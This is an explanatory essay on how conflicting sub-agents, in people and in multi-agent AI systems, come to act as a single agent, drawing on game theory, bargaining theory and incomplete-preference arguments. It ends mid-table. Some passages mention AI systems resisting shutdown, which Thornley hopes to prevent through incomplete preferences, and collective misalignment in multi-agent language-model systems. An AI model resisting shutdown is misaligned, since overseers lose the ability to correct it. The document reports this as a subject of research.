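# How sub-agents with conflicting interests come to act as one agent, in people and in multi-agent AI systems

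## What it means for many parts to act as one agent

An agent, in the loose sense common to economics, philosophy and AI research, is something whose behaviour one can predict by assuming that it has goals and acts to reach them. Many agents have parts, and the parts often have goals of their own. A company has owners, managers and staff. A person may want to sleep in but also to reach work on time. An AI product may run many language models (programs trained to predict and produce text) that pass messages and work to one another. Even when the parts want different things, the whole may still act as one agent. If it does, an observer who knows its goals can largely ignore what goes on inside it. Otherwise, the observer has to know what each part wants and how the parts affect one another.

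The idea of a divided mind is old. In *The Republic*, Plato inferred from a thirsty man's unwillingness to drink that one thing in his soul tells him to drink and another forbids it. The economist Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, described smokers who want to quit as behaving as if they had two selves continually competing for control. The AI pioneer Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, summed up work he had begun in the early 1970s on a "Society of Mind", in which thinking comes from many specialised agencies that cannot understand one another's internal languages.

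### Four definitions

A sub-agent is a part of a larger system that can be described as having a goal, such as a motive, a person's self at one moment, one copy of an AI model, or a voter. A utility function gives each outcome a number so that the agent's choices maximise the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Sub-agents show single-agent behaviour when their joint behaviour can be predicted well by ascribing one stable set of goals to the whole system. A collective agent is a group that shows single-agent behaviour, whatever its members want individually.

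These definitions depend only on behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) likewise ascribes collective agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts them. Many philosophers require more than this. Christian List and Philip Pettit, as summarised in that paper, require the group to have states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. The behavioural definition is weaker, but researchers can apply it to a school of fish, or to software whose inner states nobody knows how to interpret.

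Parts qualify as one agent too easily if the goals ascribed to them rule nothing out. We can always say that a man who diets at lunch and binges at midnight did exactly what he wanted each time, but that account will fit whatever he does tomorrow. The definition includes the words "stable" and "predict" to exclude such accounts, and Jørgensen and colleagues turn these requirements into a formal test.

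### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theory's standard example of parts that do badly because each pursues its own goal. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor offers the same terms to two bank robbers held in separate cells. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on firearms charges.

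The table below gives each outcome a payoff, with higher numbers for outcomes the prisoner likes better. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) credits Robert Axelrod with popularising these conventional numbers.

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | Tanya 3, Cinque 3 | Tanya 0, Cinque 5 |
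| **Tanya confesses** | Tanya 5, Cinque 0 | Tanya 1, Cinque 1 |

Take Tanya's side. If Cinque stays silent, she gets 3 by silence and 5 by confessing. If he confesses, she gets 0 by silence and 1 by confessing. Confessing pays her better either way, and the same sums hold for Cinque, so both confess and each gets 1. (Game theorists call such a move "dominant", which has nothing to do with one player ruling the other.)

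Mutual confession is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own strategy. If Tanya alone switched to silence, she would drop from 1 to 0. The table has no other equilibrium, since in every other cell at least one prisoner would gain by switching to confession. Yet both prisoners prefer mutual silence, which gives them 3 each. Moving from mutual confession to mutual silence is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from Tanya's lone confession to mutual silence is not, because she would lose 2, however much Cinque gained.

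If we add the two prisoners' payoffs, mutual silence gives 6, a lone confession 5 and mutual confession 2, so the best result for the pair as a whole requires moves that neither prisoner will make. But adding payoffs assumes a common scale on which to compare Tanya's freedom with Cinque's. The dilemma and the Pareto comparison don't need that scale, because they rely only on each prisoner's own ranking of the outcomes.

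If one agent made both choices in the prisoner's dilemma, there would be no dilemma. *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality* (Petersson, 2016) uses this point against people who think that talk of collective agents refutes game theory, arguing that a pair that chooses among the four outcomes as a single agent is playing a different game. So calling the prisoners a team doesn't help unless one also explains what would make them a team.

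### Shared goals, cooperation and performance

People can easily confuse a group that acts as one agent with a group whose members share a goal or cooperate, or with one that gets good results.

Members share a goal when they rank the outcomes alike. Although Tanya and Cinque both want to go free, they rank the outcomes differently because each wants their own freedom. If both cared only about the total of their two payoffs, the four outcomes would be worth 6, 5, 5 and 2 to each of them. Silence would then be the better move whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

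But Petersson, following the economist Michael Bacharach, shows that with other payoffs, two players can fail to coordinate even when both care about the total. Suppose a player who confesses alone gets 7 and the silent partner gets 0, while each gets 6 if both stay silent and 4 if both confess. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the totals are now 12 for mutual silence, 7 for a lone confession and 8 for mutual confession. A player who expects the other to confess does best for the pair by confessing too (8 against 7), so both can end up confessing, for a total of 8, when they could have had 12. Gold and Colman argue that players can avoid this by asking "What do we want?" instead of "What do I want?" Each then looks for the best combination of moves and does her own part in it. This works reliably only if each knows that the other reasons the same way.

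Agents can cooperate without sharing a goal. In another story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, and Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each would most like to have both caps, so the choice between giving and keeping has the same structure as the prisoners' choice. If they swap, both gain, and neither has come to want anything new. Many such exchanges happen in markets, and Jørgensen and colleagues count a market of buyers and sellers among the groups that people might intuitively see as a unit even though the members have different objectives. Whether such a market is a collective agent depends on whether one stable set of goals predicts what it does, and a single swap is very weak evidence for that.

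How well a group performs is separate from whether it acts as one agent. When strangers guess an animal's weight, the average may beat most of the individual guesses, but the crowd has no goal. A committee can pursue one goal for years and do it very badly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore distinguish collective agency from collective intelligence, which concerns how well a group solves problems. The two may well go together in practice. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) links effective performance to both alignment on shared objectives and complementary contributions from members. This claim concerns what makes such groups work well, and its evidence comes from measures of coordination, so a high score on a task would not by itself show that a group has a goal.

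### Bargaining, commitment and domination

Bargaining means reaching an agreement that every party prefers to what happens without one. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, here 1 each. Both prisoners prefer the 3 each they would get from mutual silence, so they have something to agree on. They could also toss a coin over who confesses alone, but each would then get only 2.5 on average. An agreement will not hold without enforcement, though. Each prisoner wants the other to stay silent whatever she or he plans to do, so neither can learn the other's plans from a promise of silence (an argument of Robert Aumann's that Gold and Colman report for a related game). And if Tanya did believe Cinque's promise, she would get 5 by confessing and only 3 by staying silent.

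Commitment means ruling out a later choice, attaching a penalty to it or making it conditional, so that others, or one's own later self, can rely on it. Suppose that before the arrest Tanya and Cinque arrange a penalty worth 3 for whoever confesses. Confessing alone now yields 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 from silence. Confessing when the other also confesses yields 1 − 3 = −2, less than the 0 from silence. Silence is now better whatever the other does, as it would be with any penalty above 2. The penalty may be only a ruined reputation. Petersson cites David Hume on the penalty of never being trusted again.

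In domination, one part controls the others and decides their joint behaviour without needing their agreement. If Tanya controlled both moves, she would confess and keep Cinque silent, giving her 5 and him 0. The total is lower than under mutual silence, and Cinque does worse than he would with no arrangement. Yet no Pareto improvement is available, because every other outcome is worse for Tanya. The pair would also be very easy to predict, since its joint moves would follow Tanya's utility function alone.

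An outsider cannot always tell these arrangements apart from the moves alone. Two prisoners who both stay silent act like a single agent that maximises either their total payoff or the smaller of their two payoffs. They may also have agreed to stay silent through bargaining, or have a boss who likes silence. To find out which, the outsider would have to change the payoffs and watch what the prisoners do next.

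### Where the question arises

The parts may be one person's successive selves, the members of a human group, tendencies inside one neural network, copies of one AI model, or different models under a coordinator, an agent that assigns work to other agents.

A person's wants can change over time without coming into conflict. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrates the difference with a hotel room. Normally, if he knows he will want to watch the late movie, he makes sure the room has a television. His present self plans on behalf of the later one, as though a "superself" were refereeing fairly among all his momentary selves. Sometimes, though, he knows he will want to watch but wishes he wouldn't, so he asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra for it. In this case his selves take turns in command, with strong preferences about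 what happens during one another's turns, and no superself referees among them. Schelling claims only that people act *as if* they had such selves.

Which sub-agent wins can depend on little more than timing. As a boy, Schelling was inspired by a film about the Antarctic to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. He would wake up cold in the night and resolve to put the blanket back the next night, but at bedtime he was warm and left it off again. His warm self mildly dominated his cold self because it made the choice at bedtime, though from the outside this looks like a settled policy.

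The same question arises for human groups. Schelling observed in 1980 that economics textbooks treated the consumer and the business owner each as a single person. Theorists had begun to recognise a couple of decades earlier that a board of directors might not decide like one person, but had only recently begun to consider families. He suggested that an ordinary person might not behave like a single-minded individual either. People still say that a country wants something or that a company is pursuing a strategy. Jørgensen and colleagues regard such statements as approximations that can nonetheless help with prediction.

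The sub-agents inside one AI system may be tendencies produced by training, such as one towards pleasing the user and another towards refusing dangerous requests, or they may be components with separate jobs. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning (training by reward), the actor picks actions that the critic will score highly, and the critic estimates the reward. Neither maximises the reward itself, but together they behave as if they did. Minsky expected a mind's agencies to exploit one another more than they cooperate, with managing agencies to settle conflicts over limited resources. He also doubted that such conflicts would last. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* reproduces Minsky's principle that the longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker the agent becomes among its competitors, until others take control. This principle is relevant to the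 argument that internal conflict will keep AI systems from pursuing any single goal.

Two copies of one model have the same training, but they can still conflict as Tanya and Cinque do, for instance if one negotiates for a buyer and the other for the seller. Unlike Tanya and Cinque, though, each copy has reason to expect the other to reason as it does. If both are certain to make the same move, only the cells with 3 each and 1 each are possible, and silence starts to look sensible. The earlier argument for confessing held Cinque's move fixed while varying Tanya's, and it is open to dispute whether that is legitimate for copies. Jørgensen and colleagues mention that a different notion of rationality may be relevant when agents meet copies of themselves or can read one another's parameters (the numbers set during training).

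*Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) distinguishes centralised multi-agent systems, in which a core agent acts as "central planner", from decentralised ones, in which agents interact as equals, and from hybrids of the two. A central planner can dominate the other agents, but it determines the group's behaviour only if they do what it assigns. Without a planner, the group's behaviour emerges from the agents' interactions and need not resemble that of any member. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes how coordination among models can amplify or overturn their individual biases, or create new ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "emergent collective agency" to describe populations of agents that develop capabilities or goals that no single agent has.

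## Theory: how bargaining can merge several goals into one

Suppose several agents with different utility functions want to act together, perhaps by having a machine or an official choose for them. They have to agree on what to maximise. The economist John Harsanyi gave the standard answer in 1955: a group that is consistent and respects whatever its members agree on must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

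### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield each outcome with a known probability. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state it with two premises. Each member, and the group as a whole, ranks lotteries by expected utility. And whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group (a condition called Pareto indifference). The group's utility function must then have the form

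U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + c

with one weight w per member and a constant c that makes no difference to any choice. These premises still allow negative weights, so the group could count a member's liking for an option against it. To rule that out, we add that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does.

An example with two members shows why the group's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Three options are worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5) to them. Each member expects 5 from a fair coin toss between the first two options, so each is indifferent between the toss and (5, 5). By Pareto indifference, the group is indifferent too. But the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility, so it values the toss at the average of its values for (10, 0) and (0, 10). It must therefore value (5, 5) at that same average, and similar reasoning fixes its value for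 every other mixture. Only a weighted sum plus a constant meets these conditions. The group therefore can't prefer an even split to a coin toss that leaves one member with nothing, unless the members' own utilities already include a taste for fairness.

The theorem does not determine the weights. They also depend on the units of utility, since doubling all of one member's utilities changes none of that member's choices, and halving that member's weight cancels the effect on the group. A bigger limitation is that the theorem assumes the group ranks lotteries as a single rational agent would. It shows what kind of goal such a group would have, but not whether a real group would come to have one.

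*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gets closer to that. It considers two parties, such as two nations or a couple with a household robot, who must agree on a policy for a shared machine or else fall back on separate machines that may compete. A policy specifies what the machine does after anything it might observe. Critch assumes only that the parties want a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making the other worse off, and that the machine can choose between policies at random. He doesn't assume that the parties have joint preferences.

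By randomising between two policies, the parties can achieve any pair of expected utilities on the line between those the two policies give. The achievable pairs, plotted on a graph, therefore fill a shape with no dents. Pareto-optimal policies lie on its upper-right edge, and at any point there we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, even if nobody considered weights when negotiating it.

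### When the parts hold different beliefs

Harsanyi assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Danan and colleagues list results, starting in 1979, showing that this kind of aggregation is impossible when members act on differing beliefs. Critch and Russell (2017) give an example of the problem in *Servant of Many Masters*.

Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

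A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20 whatever r is. So Alice can get the whole cake only if r is at least 2/3, and Bob only if r is at most 1/3, whatever the cake's colour. Using the colour to break ties doesn't help. At r = 2/3 the robot could give Alice a red cake and split a green one, but then Bob would expect only 18.

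The robot needs weights that change as events unfold. Under Critch's rule, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what actually happened. If two parties start with equal weights and gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the event that occurred, their weights become 4 to 1. A second such event would make them 16 to 1. Alice and Bob's weights become 9 to 1 when the cake turns out to be red, which is easily enough for the robot to give Alice all of it. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party. If the parties share all their beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's sum with fixed weights.

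This is consistent with the claim that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights. Those weights are fixed when the parties compare whole policies in advance, each using their own probabilities. They appear to change only when we look at the robot's decisions one by one. Critch proves that the same policy would be optimal for a single agent who believes that a hidden coin toss has put it either in the world Alice describes, where only her utility counts, or in the world Bob describes, where only his does. As evidence comes in, that agent updates its beliefs about how the coin landed.

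So the robot has one stable set of goals, but an odd one. Someone who watched it favour Alice more and more might well think its goals were drifting. To predict its behaviour, they would need to know each party's initial weight and beliefs.

The result assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. In practice, learning how sure Bob is about green should make Alice less sure about red, which would leave them less to bet on. Also, if the cake turns out to be green, Alice loses the bet, gets nothing, and would be happy to see someone reprogram the robot. Critch and Russell caution that the parties still have to uphold the contract at that point.

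### Nash bargaining and a two-day deal

The theory so far leaves open which weights the parties will agree on. That is a bargaining problem, and the mathematician John Nash founded its formal theory in 1950. In his solution, the parties choose the achievable outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If A gets a and B gets b, and they would get d_A and d_B without a deal, they maximise

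(a − d_A) × (b − d_B).

Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. Its outcome leaves no room for a Pareto improvement. It treats the parties alike when their positions are alike. Its outcome doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's utility. And the outcome stays the same if we remove options the parties wouldn't have picked.

Suppose A and B bargain on two days, and each gets 0 on any day without a deal. On day one they can agree on any payoffs a and b with a + b = 10. The product ab = a(10 − a) is largest at a = 5, so they agree on (5, 5). On day two they can agree on any payoffs with a + 2b = 20, so A gives up two units for each unit B gains. The product ab = b(20 − 2b) is largest at b = 5, so they agree on (10, 5).

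| Arrangement | Day one | Day two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They bargain afresh each day | (5, 5) | (10, 5) | (15, 10) |
| They keep a two-day deal | (0, 10) | (20, 0) | (20, 10) |
| B reopens the two-day deal | (0, 10) | (10, 5) | (10, 15) |

They can do better than this, because A gives up only one unit for each unit B gains on day one, and more than that on day two. In the two-day deal, B takes everything on day one and A takes everything on day two. A ends up with 20 instead of 15 and B still has 10, which is a Pareto improvement. Nash's formula gives the same outcome if they bargain once over the two-day totals, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point.

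But by day two B already has its 10. If B can reopen the deal, the two bargain again and get (10, 5) that day, for a total of (10, 15). A expects this and refuses the deal, because it would get only 10 in total, compared with 15 from daily bargaining. They therefore return to daily bargaining and get (15, 10).

B gains nothing from this deal, since it gets 10 either way. If both parties treat daily bargaining as their fallback, the disagreement point is (15, 10), and Nash's formula gives totals of (17.5, 11.25), so both gain. But B could also reopen this deal on day two and would still finish with 15, so A would refuse it for the same reason.

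When A and B bargain separately each day, no fixed weighted sum of their payoffs explains both of their choices. Choosing (5, 5) on day one requires equal weights, under which all splits tie. But with equal weights the pair would choose (20, 0) on day two, and choosing (10, 5) instead requires B's weight to be twice A's. The two-day deal, however, is exactly what a single agent would choose if it gave A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 3. On day one, 10 units for B score 30 and 10 units for A score 20. On day two, 20 units for A score 40 and 10 units for B score 30. So A and B can behave like one agent with a fixed goal only if something stops B from reopening the deal, such as an enforceable contract or a reputation that B wants to keep.

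### Committees with vetoes

Some groups never agree on how to weight their members' goals and act only when no member objects. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argues that such groups are a better model of many real systems than an agent with a utility function.

His example is a committee that has a pizza and receives offers to swap it for another. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms. The other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni. The committee will swap plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for both, but it will never swap pepperoni for mushroom or the reverse, because one member would veto it. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that it neither ranks these two pizzas nor finds them equally good. An agent that found them equally good would swap back and forth for free, and a small bonus would make it prefer one, but this committee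 keeps the pizza it has even when offered the bonus.

Nobody can exploit such a committee with a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it where it began but poorer. Every trade the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and neither worse off, so it can't return to its starting point with less. Its choices do depend on history, however, so we can't predict them without knowing what it already has. If it is offered pepperoni first, it will keep the pepperoni and turn down mushroom, and vice versa.

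More generally, Wentworth claims that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. We give each option a position in space, with one axis for each member's utility. Plain cheese goes at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1) and both toppings at (1, 1). The committee prefers one option to another if it is at least as high on every axis and higher on at least one. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of axes that reproduces them, which is 2 in this example. A complete ranking needs only one axis, so an ordinary agent with a utility function is a committee with one member. The construction works for any agent whose preferences contain no cycles, so it isn't evidence that the agent has separate parts.

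The parts of a market are separate traders. If each maximises their own utility, they will leave no easy profits for an outsider, but the market as a whole generally has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on who holds the wealth, which depends on past trades. Economists say such a market has no "representative agent". Wentworth also conjectured that human behaviour resembles that of a committee of utility maximisers, though he left out uncertainty, which he called a wide-open problem.

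The veto committee is closely related to Harsanyi's group. Danan and colleagues extend his theorem to groups with incomplete preferences by giving the group a set of weightings instead of one. The group ranks one lottery at least as high as another only if its weighted sum is at least as high under every weighting in the set. If the set contains every possible non-negative weighting, the group can rank two options only when its members are unanimous, like the pizza committee. If the members agree to discard some weightings, the group may be able to rank more pairs. When only one weighting is left, the group ranks options by Harsanyi's weighted sum.

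### Whether contracts complete the preferences

The members have a reason to narrow the set down. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023), one speaker defends Wentworth's position, which expects systems to avoid money pumps but often fail to take every certain gain. The other expects a market of sufficiently competent traders to do both. Wentworth later came to agree with the second speaker, and *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues for that view.

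In one example, John and David share a pizza and will get a few random offers to swap it. Either can veto a swap. Their utilities are as follows.

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheese** | 0 | 0 |
| **Mushroom** | 1 | 2 |
| **Pepperoni** | 2 | 3 |
| **Anchovy** | 3 | 1 |
| **Sausage** | 4 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. No utility function fits these preferences. If having no preference means having equal utility, then mushroom equals anchovy and anchovy equals pepperoni, so mushroom must equal pepperoni, but both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences "strongly incomplete" when, as here, one option is unranked against two others that are ranked against each other. The four pizzas in Wentworth's older example don't have this problem, because under the later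 paper's definitions we can give them utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 2 and say that the committee keeps its current pizza when there is a tie.

John and David can both gain from a contract in which each gives up one veto. John agrees to allow switches from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees to allow switches from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose this moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to anchovy and another 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. John loses 0.1 on the first shift and gains 0.2 on the second, while David gains 0.2 on the first and loses 0.1 on the second. Each is 0.1 better off, and the chance of ending up with anchovy hasn't changed.

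If the second shift were 30 points instead, David would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, so he wouldn't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. When the two sign, a random draw decides whether each loses his veto, with the odds set to keep the overall chance of anchovy the same. The contract then only shifts some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both want. As long as the group's preferences are strongly incomplete, some contract of this kind is available, so a group that keeps taking such gains will stop only when it has a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that sub-agents have an incentive to merge into a single utility maximiser.

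The paper lists several weaknesses in its argument. John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which is inconsistent, although it would make sense if a designer or a training process set up the preferences beforehand. If the two disagree about which offers are likely, no odds may suit both, and they might need to add bets or insurance.

Elliott Thornley objects that the argument depends on how the group makes decisions. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he had already claimed that money-pump arguments rest on substantive assumptions that may well be false. He has a practical interest in the question because he hopes to keep AI systems from resisting shutdown by giving them incomplete preferences. He proposes that an agent should avoid any sequence of trades if another available sequence would score at least as high on all its utility functions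 and higher on one. If the agent has mushroom and knows that it can swap for anchovy and then for pepperoni, it won't stay with mushroom. It may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, and it still ranks neither above the other. It misses no certain gain, so it has nothing to gain from a contract. An agent that can't see ahead will miss some gains, but it won't know this and so has no reason to change its preferences.

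Wentworth replied that real agents don't know in advance which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery and apply the same rule to it. For example, if an agent lacks a preference between keeping mushroom and gambling on later offers, neither choice is a mistake by its own standards.

Thornley's rule works better for one agent with unranked options than for two people with vetoes. John would have to accept anchovy, which he likes less than mushroom, in the hope of getting pepperoni. But once they have the anchovy, David would rather keep it. David is then in the same position as B on day two, so John would want a contract before agreeing to the first swap. That contract would only have to cover this one plan, rather than complete all of the pair's preferences.

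The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has another objection to the rule. Suppose an agent swaps A for B, which it doesn't rank against A, and can now swap B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley's rule forbids the second swap because the agent could have kept the original A. Gustafsson thinks this should no longer matter, because A is gone and nothing the agent can still choose is better than the worse version. Thornley replies that the agent never has to act against its preferences, because its past options only affect choices where it has no preference.

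Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, supports Thornley with proofs. Under his rule, an agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless another plan it now finds acceptable has previously beaten it. He proves that agents who follow this rule while looking ahead never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He concludes that these agents can come to act, to some extent, as if their preferences were complete when unforeseen options turn up, but that some choices will remain arbitrary however many decisions they face.

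Petersen compares such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. Wentworth objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so Petersen has only moved the completion to the beginning. Both have a point about predicting behaviour. An observer who sees the plan can treat the agent as having one goal while it carries out that plan, but can't use that goal to predict which plan it will pick next time.

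### Coalitions instead of a summed utility

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, doubts that sub-agents should merge into one utility maximiser. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) treats an agent's goals as sub-agents that look after their own interests and bargain over how those goals develop. Ngo has since argued that sub-agents would do better to agree on a decision procedure than on a sum to maximise.

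His main example is again a cake for Alice and Bob, but now each values cake in proportion to the amount they get. If they build an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it gives the whole cake to whoever has the higher weight. With equal weights it doesn't care who gets the cake, so the smallest bribe could sway it. They might toss a coin to decide whose weight is higher, but the loser would then have a reason to break the deal. And a utility maximiser can't prefer the coin toss to both of its results, so it can't value the toss for being fair.

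Critics reply that Ngo hasn't taken the proportional utilities seriously. Suppose two people share a budget of 12, and a cake costs 1 to deliver to one of them and 2 to the other, but neither knows yet who will be the cheaper one. If they divide the budget equally, one gets 6 cakes and the other gets 3, so each expects 4.5. If the merged agent spends it all on whoever is cheaper, each has an even chance of 12 cakes or none, and so expects 6. Both prefer this if their utility is proportional to the amount of cake they get. If each extra slice is worth less than the last, maximizing the sum of their utilities leads to sharing anyway. With Critch and Russell's numbers, the utilities add up to 40 if the cake is split and 30 if one person gets it all, so equal weights favor splitting it.

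Ngo accepts this for ideal bargainers but thinks it fails in even slightly less ideal settings. Alice and Bob have an incentive to misreport what it costs to supply them. Whoever ends up with nothing will want to leave the deal. Outsiders can also manipulate the merged agent. For instance, a friend of Alice's could offer it cheap food on condition that Alice gets to eat it.

Ngo therefore looks for procedures that are incentive-compatible, meaning that each part does best by participating honestly. One example is "I cut, you choose", where the person cutting the cake has good reason to cut it evenly and nobody has to report any utilities. It isn't foolproof, though. If I know that you love icing, I can put most of the icing on a small piece and keep the large one. For an agent made of many parts, Ngo suggests different procedures for different jobs. The parts could bet in a prediction market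 on what will happen, so that those with better forecasts gain influence, much as they do under Critch's rule. They could bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan and receive its reward, which gives them no reason to bid more than they expect the plan to earn. They could vote on what the whole agent should value.

Ngo favours a random ballot for the vote, which picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose that two parts have half the votes each, and that their favourite options are worth (10, 0) and (0, 10). If each votes for its favourite, each expects 5. If there is also a compromise worth (6, 6), both would gain by voting for it. But if only one does, it expects 3 and the other expects 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the parts need some way to hold each other to the compromise. Ngo himself points out another weakness: parts have an incentive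 to start from extreme positions to win larger concessions.

Ngo also draws on work by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who rejects the independence axiom of expected utility theory. By that axiom, an agent that prefers one lottery to another still does so after each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery. An agent that obeys the axiom can't prefer a coin toss between two prizes to both of the prizes themselves. Nash's formula breaks this rule. If the disagreement point is (0, 0), then (10, 0) and (0, 10) both have a product of 0, but a coin toss between them has expected gains of (5, 5) and a product of 25. So a group that follows the formula can prefer the toss for its fairness. But once the coin lands, the result has a product of 0, and another toss would again have a higher product. The group therefore has to remember that it has already tossed the coin and stick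 to the result.

Bargaining does not guarantee single-agent behaviour. Ngo concedes that an observer may not be able to summarise what such a procedure does in terms of beliefs or goals. He hopes that the market's prices could serve as its beliefs and the outcome of the vote as its goals, but he calls the whole theory vague and tentative. Critics add that some capable agents, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula, show no sign of internal bargaining. Ngo replies that such a program can calculate far enough ahead to do without second opinions, but that no agent can do this in the real world.

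Another objection is that an ordinary agent doesn't need to be built as a coalition, because it can choose to heed others by working out what a coalition would endorse and doing that. Ngo compares this to saying that economists don't need the concept of a company because individuals could write all the contracts separately. The concept is still useful for explaining what people do, and he expects the same of coalitions. Heeding others in this way is also demanding, because the agent has to commit to following their answer before it knows what that will be, and then follow it even if it would rather not.

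## Theory: how commitments hold over time and between programs

The two-day bargain between A and B fell apart because B could take its share on the first day and reopen the deal on the second. People have the same trouble with their own plans. Someone who decides on Sunday to get up early all week has to rely on her Monday self, who would rather sleep. People can enforce a plan with a commitment device, an outside arrangement such as a locked savings account or a contract with a friend. They also keep some resolutions that nobody enforces. Such a resolution is a personal rule, and a person keeps it because she takes one breach as a sign that more will follow.

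### Why preferences change as a reward gets closer

People generally value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which every day of delay removes the same proportion of the value that is left. The psychiatrist George Ainslie has argued since the 1970s that people naturally discount hyperbolically, so that value drops steeply over the first days of delay and slowly after that. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, gives the most common formula:

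V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is what the reward would be worth at once, D is the delay, and k measures the person's impatience.

Suppose k is 1 per day and someone can have either 60 on a certain day or 100 the day after. Five days ahead, the smaller reward is worth 60/6 = 10 to her and the larger one 100/7 = 14.3, so she plans to wait for the larger. When the day comes, the smaller reward is worth 60 and the larger one 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. She changes her mind half a day before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 40, without learning anything new about either.

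The economist Robert Strotz pointed out in 1956 that every discount curve except the exponential one produces reversals of this kind. Suppose the person's curve is exponential, so that a reward loses half its value with each day of delay. At the moment of choice she compares 60 with 50, as before. Five days earlier she compares 1.9 with 1.6. The smaller reward leads by the same ratio, 6 to 5, however early she compares them. She is very impatient, but she never plans to wait, so she doesn't reverse her decision when the time comes.

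In a review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures recounts that Ainslie often asked a roomful of people to choose between two imaginary cheques. More than half usually preferred $100 now to $200 in three years, but virtually everyone preferred $200 in nine years to $100 in six. Pigeons choosing between amounts of real food reverse their preferences in the same way, so the pattern can't come only from human culture.

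A rival explanation is that a reward within reach arouses an appetite that overwhelms an otherwise consistent person. Ainslie doubts that this explains every case. People who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often did not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six, though neither choice offered any money soon. People also put off tedious jobs, which do not obviously arouse any appetite.

### Choosing a whole series at once

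Now suppose the choice between 60 and 100 comes up every five days, and on the first day she must decide once for the whole series. The table shows what each reward is worth to her on that first day.

| Choice | Smaller reward | Larger reward | Running total, smaller | Running total, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 60.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 |
| **Second** | 10.0 | 14.3 | 70.0 | 64.3 |
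| **Third** | 5.5 | 8.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| **Fourth** | 3.8 | 5.9 | 79.2 | 78.5 |
| **Fifth** | 2.9 | 4.5 | 82.1 | 83.0 |

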